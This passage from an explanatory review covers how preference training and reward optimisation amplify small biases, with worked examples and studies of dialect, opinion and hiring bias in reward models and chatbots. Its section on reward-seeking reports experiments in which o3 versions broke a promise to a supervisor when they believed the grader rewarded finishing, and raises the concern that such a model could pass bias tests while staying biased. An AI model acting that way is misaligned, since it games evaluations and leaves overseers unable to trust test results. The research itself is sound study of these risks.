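Social prejudice can enter the reward in either way. A rater who shares a stereotype may find the stereotyped reply more plausible. When a user states a prejudice as fact, a reply that supports the user also endorses the prejudice, so a rater who just likes supportive replies will reward it. The covariance formula covers these cases too, since g can stand for any behaviour. But the experiments measured only sycophancy, so they don't show how often rewards favour prejudice.

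### Raters who punish open prejudice

Few raters would knowingly choose a reply that insults an ethnic group over an equally useful one that doesn't, and developers sometimes ask them to judge how harmless a reply is as well as how helpful. In these cases, preference training strongly discourages that kind of bias, as the 3.4% in the table shows. Training still has no built-in reason to avoid bias, because the discouragement comes from the raters and disappears wherever they don't supply it.

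Punishing open prejudice can also allow subtler forms to increase. Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can prefer one type of reply in most comparisons even though its average reward is lower, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that 27% of the base model's replies contain a subtle stereotype, 3% contain an open insult and 70% are unbiased. Against unbiased replies, the subtle ones win 60% of comparisons and the insulting ones win 1%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the subtle replies then have a reward 0.41 higher than the unbiased ones, and the insulting replies have a reward 4.60 lower.

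Training at β = 5 nearly eliminates the insults but raises the subtle stereotypes from 27% of replies to 75%. Someone who tested the finished chatbot only for insults would find a great improvement. Comparing average rewards would also be misleading, because the biased replies average 0.09 lower than the unbiased ones, which suggests that the reward works against bias. The averages predict the direction of the change only when optimisation is very weak (β below about 0.1 in this example).

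Developers can also reward fairness on purpose. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built a set of realistic situations for training traits such as truthfulness and fairness. In this kind of training, designers give the model a reason to avoid some biases.

### Selection and reward-seeking

The word "incentive" can mislead here, because it suggests that the model wants reward and works out how to get it. The argument depends only on selection. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, along with any habit those replies have in common. In the 30% example, the share rises to 84% whether or not the model knows that a reward exists.

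*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) illustrates the difference with a well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles because this earned a high reward, though the program had no concept of a reward. Meinke contrasts it with a model that could cheat on a programming task but does it honestly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. The second model behaves as its designers intended, but only because it expects that behavior to be rewarded.

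*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this second pattern reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal this when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs and checked whether its behaviour changed.

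Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run, which aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

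Of the two copies of a late version, the one that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader therefore came to matter much more as training went on. In separate programming tests, the late version was also more inclined to follow the grader's supposed coding style preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training.

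It is unclear how widely this holds. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks current models are mostly reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. That might explain why it appears in some models and not in others.

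If simple selection has made a model's replies stereotyped, the model's beliefs about graders should not affect them. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, might avoid stereotypes when it expects a grader to penalise them and produce them otherwise, so it could pass a test for bias and still be biased in use. Højmark and colleagues raise this worry about safety tests in general, but the experiments described here did not involve prejudice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and a tendency to stereotype could be one such trait.

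### Rewards checked for correctness

For some tasks, a program can set the reward without raters by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward favours a bad answer, someone has specified the check badly. A reward learned from preferences, however, can favour a bad answer and still accurately reflect what raters like.

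Rewarding correct answers works well against stereotypes that cause mistakes, even if no rater notices the stereotype. Suppose a logic puzzle refers to a surgeon as "she", and a model that assumes surgeons are men confuses the surgeon with someone else. If the base model makes this mistake 30% of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, training at β = 5 cuts the error rate to 0.3%.

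Checking the answer doesn't catch a stereotype that has no effect on it. Code that passes its tests earns the same reward whether or not its sample data make every nurse a woman and every engineer a man. Because the reward is the same, training leaves such stereotypes about as common as they were in the base model, unless they are correlated with something that does affect the score.

The check can even reward a prejudice when the answers it counts as correct contain it. Suppose a model must say whether past managers accepted or rejected each applicant. The managers rejected 60% of the able applicants from one group, and nothing in the applications shows which ones. For these applicants, answering "rejected" earns an average reward of 0.6, and answering "accepted" earns 0.4. If the base model gives each answer half the time, training at β = 5 raises the probability of "rejected" to 73%. Without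 a KL penalty, the model gets the highest reward by answering "rejected" for every able applicant from that group.

This check is badly specified by Shapira and colleagues' standard if the developers want to know who can do the job. But they can't detect the fault from the managers' records alone, as with any biased test labels.

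## How optimising a reward enlarges a small bias

When past managers had rejected 60% of a group's able applicants, a model rewarded for matching their decisions scored highest by answering "rejected" for all of them. A slight preference among raters on a matter of taste can likewise become a strong one in a chatbot, because training favours whatever scores highest, better replies can also happen to be the biased ones, and raters tend to like familiar text.

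### How a 51% majority can win every time

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and 51% of raters prefer A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use this case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to show what happens when training has no KL penalty. A reward model that matches the raters' preferences exactly gives A a reward about 0.04 higher than B, because ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04. If the chatbot answers A with probability p, its average reward is 0.04 × p higher than if it always answered B. This is largest when p is 1, so the chatbot that earns the most reward always answers A, even though 49% of raters prefer B.

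Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. A model that always answers A gives a randomly chosen rater their preferred answer 51% of the time. A model that answers A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time does so 50.02% of the time (0.51² + 0.49²). The difference is only about one percentage point, but training still moves the model towards always answering A, because the average reward includes no bonus for sometimes answering B.

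Best-of-N sampling can also enlarge a small bias, because it depends only on how the rewards rank, not on how far apart they are. Suppose answer A gets a slightly higher reward than answer B, and the base model gives each answer half the time. The best of 16 replies is B only if all 16 are B, which happens on average once in 65,536 prompts.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to cause this kind of collapse, which researchers often blame on too little exploration during training or on a weak penalty. On this view, a KL penalty only works against the collapse, so developers have to tune it carefully.

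Developers want a single answer when only one is right. If 51% of raters recognise the correct answer to a sum, a chatbot that always gives it is better than one that gives it 51% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want the chatbot's shares of answers to match the raters' only where the answer depends on opinion or taste. One of their examples is a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Even trained raters often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite two projects with disagreement rates of 23% and 37%.

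### How the base model's leaning multiplies the raters'

Most preference training does include a KL penalty, which keeps B from disappearing completely. The best possible model then gives each reply its base probability times exp(β × r), divided by Z. Dividing this expression for A by the same expression for B removes Z:

new odds = base odds × exp(β × (r_A − r_B))

The odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so a 70/30 split has odds of 7/3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, exp(r_A − r_B) is exactly the raters' odds of preferring A. Therefore

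new odds = base odds × (raters' odds)^β

If the base model gives A 70% of the time, 70% of raters prefer A, and β is 1, the new odds are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9. The trained model gives A 49 times out of 58, or 84% of the time, although neither the base model nor the raters leaned that far. (Xiao and colleagues write β for the weight of the penalty, but at 1 the two are equal.) The last three columns of the table show A's share after training:

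| Share of A in the base model | Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 51% | 55% | 98% |
| 70% | 51% | 71% | 74% | 99% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The reward model in these examples makes no mistakes, so a better one wouldn't reduce the skew. At β = 1, all the extra skew comes from the base model. Earlier research often attributed skewed preferences in chatbots to the reward model, either because one score can't represent people who disagree or because the reward model had too few comparisons to learn from.

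Multiplying odds is the right way to combine two independent pieces of evidence. If a car was equally likely to be red or blue, and two witnesses who are each right 70% of the time independently say it was red, the chance that it was red is 84%. But the base model's leaning comes from text that people wrote, not from evidence about what raters want. Raters probably share many of the writers' assumptions, so training can count the same stereotype twice.

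The trained model matches the raters, whatever they prefer, only if β is 1 and the base model gives both answers equally often, which no real language model does for every question. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with others from the same mathematical family does not fix the problem. Stopping training early reduces it but can't remove it, because training moves towards a model that is itself skewed. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that would make the model's shares match the raters'.

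When the base model very strongly favours one answer, raters' preferences have little effect. If it gives A 99% of the time and 70% of raters prefer B, training at β = 1 lowers A's share only to 98%. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where a minority's preferences have almost no effect on a chatbot's answers, but in this example it is the majority whose preference is practically disregarded.

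Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt they generated two replies and compared their probabilities. The base model usually made one reply far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. This is weaker evidence of collapse than it seems, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. A long reply is therefore usually far less probable than a short one, even if both express the same opinion. Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a possible cause. To show that training erases an opinion, researchers would have to count all the replies that express it, however worded.

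When optimisation is strong, small differences in reward matter more than the base model does. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that the odds grow exponentially with the reward gap. It gives 0.001 as an example of a low penalty weight, which makes β 1,000. If the base model makes A and B equally likely and 51% of raters prefer A, A would then become about 10¹⁷ times as likely as B.

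GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's replies can become less varied even when nothing has gone wrong in training. The model that best satisfies the objective may give almost the same reply every time.

### When the biased replies are also the better ones

Training can also spread a bias that raters dislike. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, started with a language model that produced good replies with an irrelevant feature and worse replies without it. In the main experiment, the feature was the word "AI". Another language model, GPT-4.1, stood in for the raters and ranked the replies by helpfulness and harmlessness.

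When two replies differed in little else, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79% of the time. But the replies with the word were usually better. In 41% of the comparisons used for training, only the winning reply contained the word, compared with 0.1% where only the losing reply did. Human raters' choices in a follow-up survey were similar, at 36% and 1.3%.

The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices then scored new pairs of replies that were similar except that only one contained the word. It scored the reply with the word higher in 77% of the pairs, even though GPT-4.1 tended to mark that feature down.

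This can happen because a comparison records which reply won but not why. Suppose every good reply contains the word and no poor reply does. A reward model that adds 2 for quality and nothing for the word then predicts the raters' choices exactly as well as one that adds 1 for each. Both have the same loss, so training on these comparisons does not favour the first. Their scores differ only for replies that have the quality or the word but not both.

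Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the share of replies containing the word from 19% to about 100%, as did DPO. Best-of-N selection raised the share from 20% with one reply to 60% with 16. The replies also scored higher on quality when graded by GPT-4.1, so a developer who tracked only quality would have considered the result a success.

Hahm and colleagues varied the strength of the link between bias and quality to check that it was responsible for the increase. Best-of-16 raised the share of biased replies from 11% to 33% when they were only slightly better than the unbiased ones, but did not raise it when the two kinds were about equally good.

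Best-of-N also increased the biased share with four public reward models that had not been trained on these comparisons, even though they scored replies without the word higher when the content was otherwise similar. This happened because the better replies still tended to contain the word. The result fits the covariance formula, under which a feature spreads if high-reward replies tend to have it, whatever the reason.

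The reward model can also spread the bias by itself. Hahm and colleagues used reward models trained on the skewed comparisons to train two ordinary models in which the word had no link with quality. The biased share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

An extra mention of AI does little harm, but best-of-N also amplified nine other biases, including claims that one gender is superior and promotion of particular brands. In every case, Hahm and colleagues had engineered the link between bias and quality. Their study therefore shows that this amplification can happen, but not how often, and they leave open whether it happens in ordinary training. It could if, for example, the best-written biographies of scientists in the training text were mostly about men, and a model therefore wrote better about male scientists than female ones.

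Once such a link exists, it is hard to remove the bias without losing quality. Hahm and colleagues tested three kinds of reward model designed to resist irrelevant features. With one, the biased share still reached 100%, and the trained model's replies beat the original model's over 90% of the time. The other two held the biased share to 59% and 67%, but replies from the models trained with them won only 64% and 70% of the time.

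Repeating the whole cycle with fresh comparisons worked better against the bias. By the fifth round, both replies in many of the new pairs contained the word, so it separated winners from losers less often. But quality also improved more slowly.

### Raters' taste for the familiar

If two answers have the same reward, the odds formula leaves their shares as they were in the base model. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters often break such ties because they tend to favour familiar text, a tendency it calls "typicality bias". The idea comes from psychological findings that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to take in.

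They describe the reward as

reward = true quality + α × ln(base probability)

plus a noise term that does not affect the result. The base probability stands in for familiarity, because language models give higher probabilities to text that resembles what they learned from. The number α measures how strongly raters favour familiar text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible model gives

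new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true quality)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, which widens the gap between common and rare replies of equal quality.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset of replies that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and calculated how probable each reply was under two large language models trained only to predict text. The more probable reply tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, both ±0.07.

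A reply that was one standard deviation more familiar than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than a reply that was one standard deviation less familiar. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 available pairs and adjusted for correctness, α fell only slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also checked five smaller models against four collections of comparisons. The models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence about human taste, because GPT-4 made the choices in one collection. The test also did not control for quality, and a well-written reply may be both more probable and better.

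The HelpSteer estimate has a milder form of the same problem. Two equally correct replies can still differ in clarity, completeness or length, so part of α may reflect real differences in quality. The estimate is good evidence that raters tend to prefer familiar text, but weaker evidence that they prefer it because it is familiar.

Typicality bias could strengthen a stereotype that no rater favours, because the stereotyped reply is often the more familiar one. Suppose the base model continues a sentence about a surgeon with "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30% of the time, and raters think the two equally good except that they prefer familiar text. If α is 0.57, training raises the share of "he" to 79% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 5.

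This calculation works for a single word but doesn't carry over directly to long replies. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), but their formula uses the total for the whole reply. In a 100-token reply, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the exponent at β = 5 would be about 1.03 instead of 3.85. The effect could still be large, because the total probabilities of two long replies can differ enormously, but its size is uncertain.

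### Loss of variety after preference training

Zhang and colleagues asked a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times, and it told the same one each time, about a coffee that went to the police because it got mugged. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to roll a die 600 times, it answered 4 in 297 of the rolls, 5 in 224 and never 1. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse".

Zhang and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 at several stages of training to find out when variety disappears. They measured how much its replies to the same prompt differed in meaning, where 0% means that all the replies are alike. The score was 22.5% when the model had only learned to predict text and 5.3% after DPO. Part of the drop came before DPO, when the model learned from worked examples.

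Other work attributes more of the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu in which worked examples preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After training, repeated answers all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. For factual questions, this is a fault only if the repeated answer is wrong.

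*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's output can be either less or more varied than the text it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data. But it agrees that preference training tends to reduce variety.

Some repetition also comes straight from the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories used in its later training. A cliché in a chatbot's output therefore doesn't prove that optimising a reward has amplified a bias. Showing that requires comparing the output with the training data or with the model at an earlier stage.

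Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for five jokes and their probabilities instead of a single joke. The most typical list of five jokes contains five different ones, so even a collapsed model produces some variety. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised the variety score to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level, and it raised Tülu's score after DPO from 5.3% to about 15%.

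But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for a list of all the answers, so the probabilities may add little. The method's success also doesn't show that typicality bias caused the collapse, because asking for several answers could help whatever the cause.

Restoring variety can leave bias in place. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state. With ordinary prompts, both models mostly named a few states. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities came much closer to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. If the same happened with surgeons, the method could undo the amplification but would still reproduce any skew in the web text.

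### Comparison with a classifier's cut-off

If there is a 66% chance that a blurred cook is a woman, a cut-off can turn that into the label "woman" for every such picture. Unrestrained training similarly turns a 51% preference into the same answer every time. In both cases, the majority answer scores best on each example taken separately. A KL penalty makes the change more gradual, but a large β brings it close to a cut-off.

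That cut-off depends on how often the base model gives each answer. If the base model gives B 30% of the time, B becomes the more common answer at β = 1 only if more than 70% of raters prefer it. At β = 5, 55% is enough.

As with classifiers, training can also reverse the original skew. Suppose 70% of the surgeons in a base model's stories are men, and 70% of raters prefer the version with a woman. Training at β = 1 gives an even split, but training at β = 5 makes 97% of the surgeons women, which is a larger skew than the original even if the raters only wanted to correct the imbalance.

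The effect is easier to undo in a classifier, which still produces graded scores, so a developer can move the cut-off without retraining. But preference training changes the chatbot's own probabilities. Developers can raise the temperature, a setting that makes the chatbot choose less probable words more often, but Zhang and colleagues found that this generally lowered the quality of the writing as it increased variety. If training has made an answer 10¹⁷ times less likely than its rival, the chatbot will almost never give it, even at a high temperature.

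## Which biases reward models and chatbots show

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot, so researchers test which preferences reward models have learned. They give the models pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as dialect, and compare the scores. They test finished chatbots similarly, often with job applications that are identical except for the name. Researchers have found bias with both kinds of test, but its direction depends on the task, the model and how they ask the question.

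### Dialect in reward models

Raters were more likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when nobody had told them it was in that dialect. If the people who compare chatbot replies react the same way, a reward model could learn to give replies in that dialect lower scores.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 public reward models for bias against African American English. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse reply, and used a set of rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American English. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better reply higher. All 17 were less accurate on the translations, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's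 iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the reply that gave a number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also compared the two versions' scores directly, and all 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher than the dialect version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But the models may have been penalising odd text as well as dialect, because the translations sounded somewhat artificial. In an earlier check of some of the translation rules, dialect speakers rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

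The results changed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 human-written pairs. Six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no significant preference. The mainstream version in these pairs was usually the translation, so some reward models may simply prefer original text to translations. The test also had no prompts, which is unusual for a reward model.

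The reward models tended to favour replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English. This is less clearly a fault, since some people may not want a chatbot to imitate how they speak. Mire and colleagues think researchers should work with speakers of the dialect to find out what they want.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. If only the meaning counted, the two versions would get the same score. Eight of the ten models had a significant average preference for one dialect. On average, mainstream English scored 0.43 higher on problems about algorithms, while African American English scored 0.08 higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. The difference in mathematics was not significant. All the effects were small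 compared with the usual spread of scores. Every model switched preference between topics, so the bias was not a uniform penalty on African American English.

These differences may also matter less for training than they seem to. Elle varied the dialect of the question, but training depends only on differences in reward between replies to the same question. Subtracting 0.43 from the reward for every reply to a question would therefore not affect training. The loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more worrying, because it means the reward model sometimes ranked the replies themselves differently.

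Elle also had the reward models score single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than words that appeared only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is evidence against a simple penalty for dialect words, although some of the mainstream words may have scored low because, like "regardless", they don't make sense as answers to the question.

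A preference for familiar text can't explain all of this either. Elle found that nine language models all predicted African American English less well than mainstream English. If reward models had only learned to favour familiar text, they should have given the dialect lower scores everywhere.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

Many political and social questions have no correct answer, but a reward model still scores some answers higher than others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven public reward models with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans, using 493 questions from Pew Research surveys. For each question, Elle scored every possible answer and converted the scores into percentages, with higher scores getting larger shares, then measured how far these percentages were from each group's answers.

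A perfect match scores 1. Suppose a question has four answers in order, from "not at all" to "a great deal". If everyone in a group chose the same answer and the reward model put all its weight on the next answer, the score would be 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

How well a reward model matched people's opinions depended mostly on the model. In a second data set, covering people in many countries, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the seven models tended to match the same groups of Americans best. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and almost unrelated for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.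 Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matches.

This doesn't mean the raters were mostly Southerners. A reward model that gives all the answers similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, which match a divided group better than a united one. People with extreme views may rank low partly because they tend to agree with one another. The rankings would then reflect both how divided each group is and whose opinions the reward models favour.

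Elle also tested for stereotypes, where some answers are clearly wrong. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the reward model scores three answers about who planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell, unless the text adds that the Christian has confessed. Some reward models usually scored the right answer highest, while others made many more mistakes, and the stereotypes varied between models. Using the prompt to steer the scores towards a particular group's views was not enough to remove the biases.

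### Overt and covert bias

Overt bias appears when a text names a group, such as by calling someone Black, and covert bias appears when it only hints at the group, such as through dialect. Raters can recognise an insulting reply about Black people, but to notice covert bias they would have to compare replies to two speakers who said the same thing in different dialects. Ordinary preference data does not include such comparisons.

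The best-known evidence of covert bias in language models comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024). Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method psychologists have used since 1960, in which people hear the same message in two accents and describe the speakers. Some language models described Black people favorably when the text mentioned race, but still described speakers of African American English harshly. Models trained with RLHF appeared to have the strongest covert bias, but they differed from the other models in other ways too, so the comparison could not show that RLHF was responsible.

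Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore trained models themselves and measured both kinds of bias before and after. They gave a model the start of a sentence such as "He says '...'. He is", with a tweet inside the quotation marks, and recorded the probability that the next word would be a particular trait. Their score for each trait is

association = average of ln(P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | mainstream English))

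If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the dialect version of a tweet and 0.001 after the mainstream version, that pair contributes ln 2, or 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. The test for overt bias replaces the tweets with words such as "Black" and "White".

In one study, researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, mostly on Anthropic's collection of human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Before this training, Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with mainstream English. This pattern persisted after direct preference optimization (DPO) and two other training methods. Using different comparisons, or going through the same ones three times, also made little difference, though overt associations changed more easily.

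In every model Barnhart and colleagues tested, the five traits most associated with Black people were unfavourable on average, even when the text named the group. They therefore did not find the contrast that Hofmann and colleagues had described. Their results show that preference training does not always lead models to associate Black people with favourable traits.

When the tweets in the two dialects had different meanings, nearly every model associated less prestigious jobs with African American English. That result is harder to interpret because the models may have been reacting partly to the tweets' content.

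Training on worked examples before DPO made the associations harder to change. For traits, the covert score changed by an average of 0.053 with the worked examples and 0.175 without them. The overt score changed by −0.032 with them and −0.365 without them. Developers usually use worked examples first, so DPO may have even less effect on these associations in commercial chatbots.

Barnhart and colleagues conclude that current methods do not adequately remove covert bias. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because the comparisons provided little training signal for changing how the models judged speakers. The researchers translated about 75,000 of the examples into African American English, but the raters' choices were still about which reply was more helpful or harmless. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters, and more thorough training might have had a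 larger effect.

Meta's own chatbot version of Llama 3 had been through much more training. Dialect had less effect on which traits the model favoured, but the model associated nearly all the traits, good and bad, with mainstream English. Barnhart and colleagues call this a new bias. It could also mean that after a tweet in African American English, the model gave more probability to some other kind of word and less to every trait on the list.

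### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

Hiring experiments measure decisions instead of associations. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of ten recent open models. The pretrained versions had only learned to predict text, while the post-trained versions had been through all the later stages of training.

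Each test gave a model a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked which one to call for an interview. The researchers made eight variants of one candidate by changing the name to suggest race and sex, and the graduation year to suggest age. They covered 76 occupations with ten pairs of candidates each, and repeated every choice 20 times, swapping the order of the candidates halfway through. Each model version made 121,600 choices in total.

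Post-training made the models pay more attention to qualifications, which the researchers measured by how closely a candidate's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy. It also made them more likely to agree with one another:

| | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in choices that qualifications explain | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation in choices that race, sex and age explain | 1.5% | 1.6% |
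| Candidates rejected by at least nine of the ten models | 5.6% | 17.3% |

If the models had chosen independently and at random, about 1% of candidates would have been rejected by at least nine of them. If they had agreed perfectly, they would all have rejected about half. We would expect models that are better at spotting the stronger candidate to agree more, so the rise to 17.3% is not in itself evidence of bias. But it means that a candidate whom one model wrongly rejects has less chance with the others, much as when employers all use pymetrics.

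The clearest bias was against older applicants. Post-training lowered their chance of a callback relative to younger applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, and lowered it in eight of the ten models. The largest change was in IBM's Granite 4, where the age gap grew from zero to ten points. Of the older applicants, 20.1% were rejected by at least nine of the post-trained models, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones.

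Some of this gap may arise because the researchers changed the graduation year but not the work history, so an older candidate might seem to have achieved less in a longer career. But the pretrained versions saw the same applications, so this can't explain the change unless post-training taught the models to notice it.

Post-training also made the models, on average, 1.1 to 1.5 points more likely to call back Black and female applicants, but a few models accounted for most of this change. The pretrained versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 were about seven points less likely to choose Black applicants, and post-training brought both gaps close to zero. Without these two models, the average change for race was almost zero. Leaving out Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 cut the average change for sex from 1.1 points to 0.5.

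### Models that favour women or Black applicants

Several other studies have found that finished chatbots favour groups that human employers often disadvantage. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 6,007 real job postings. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans, and asked for a yes or no on each one.

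OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It made the same decision for both applicants in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it accepted only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. The 2.12-point gap was slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap among human employers in the earlier experiment at 108 large US companies.

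None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and these gaps remained significant after a correction for testing many models. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men by 1.92 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or sex.

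Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the old bias and then became more precise. But they tested only finished models, and only one was from 2023. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, including GPT-3.5. They found that on average these models already favoured women, who were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. But most of the models suggested lower pay for women, though the gap across all industries was under three cents on the dollar. The direction of a model's bias can therefore depend on whether someone asks about hiring or pay.

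Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, likewise found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and suspected that post-training was the cause. But Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found that some systems put Black men at a particular disadvantage. Their test used language models to retrieve the résumés that best matched a job description, instead of asking a chatbot for a decision.

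The form of the question can affect a model's choice as much as the applicant's group. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado describes an experiment in which 22 models tended to choose the woman when they had to pick between two CVs, but gave men and women nearly equal ratings when they saw one CV at a time. When two candidates would get the same rating, almost any small difference can decide between them, so a forced choice can turn a slight preference into the same decision every time, much as a cut-off can turn small differences in a classifier's scores into different decisions.

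*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran that found no reliable bias. They specified 36 comparisons in advance, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, and changed only the names. None of the differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants mattered about as much as the applicants' groups did.

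A finding of no bias could mean that the model is fair, or that the test is too weak to detect bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) points out that researchers studying résumé screening rarely check whether their test could detect a bias if one existed, and often test only one set of conditions. Both practices make it hard to reconcile conflicting results.

### Gaps that cancel out across occupations

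An average gap near zero can also hide opposite gaps in different jobs. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in PNAS in November 2026, examined what happens when chatbots both write résumés and assess them. The researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompts (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026).

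The writing stage already left traces of gender. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender 81% of the time. The traces were weaker when the prompt gave more detail about the applicant's education and experience, probably because the model had less to invent.

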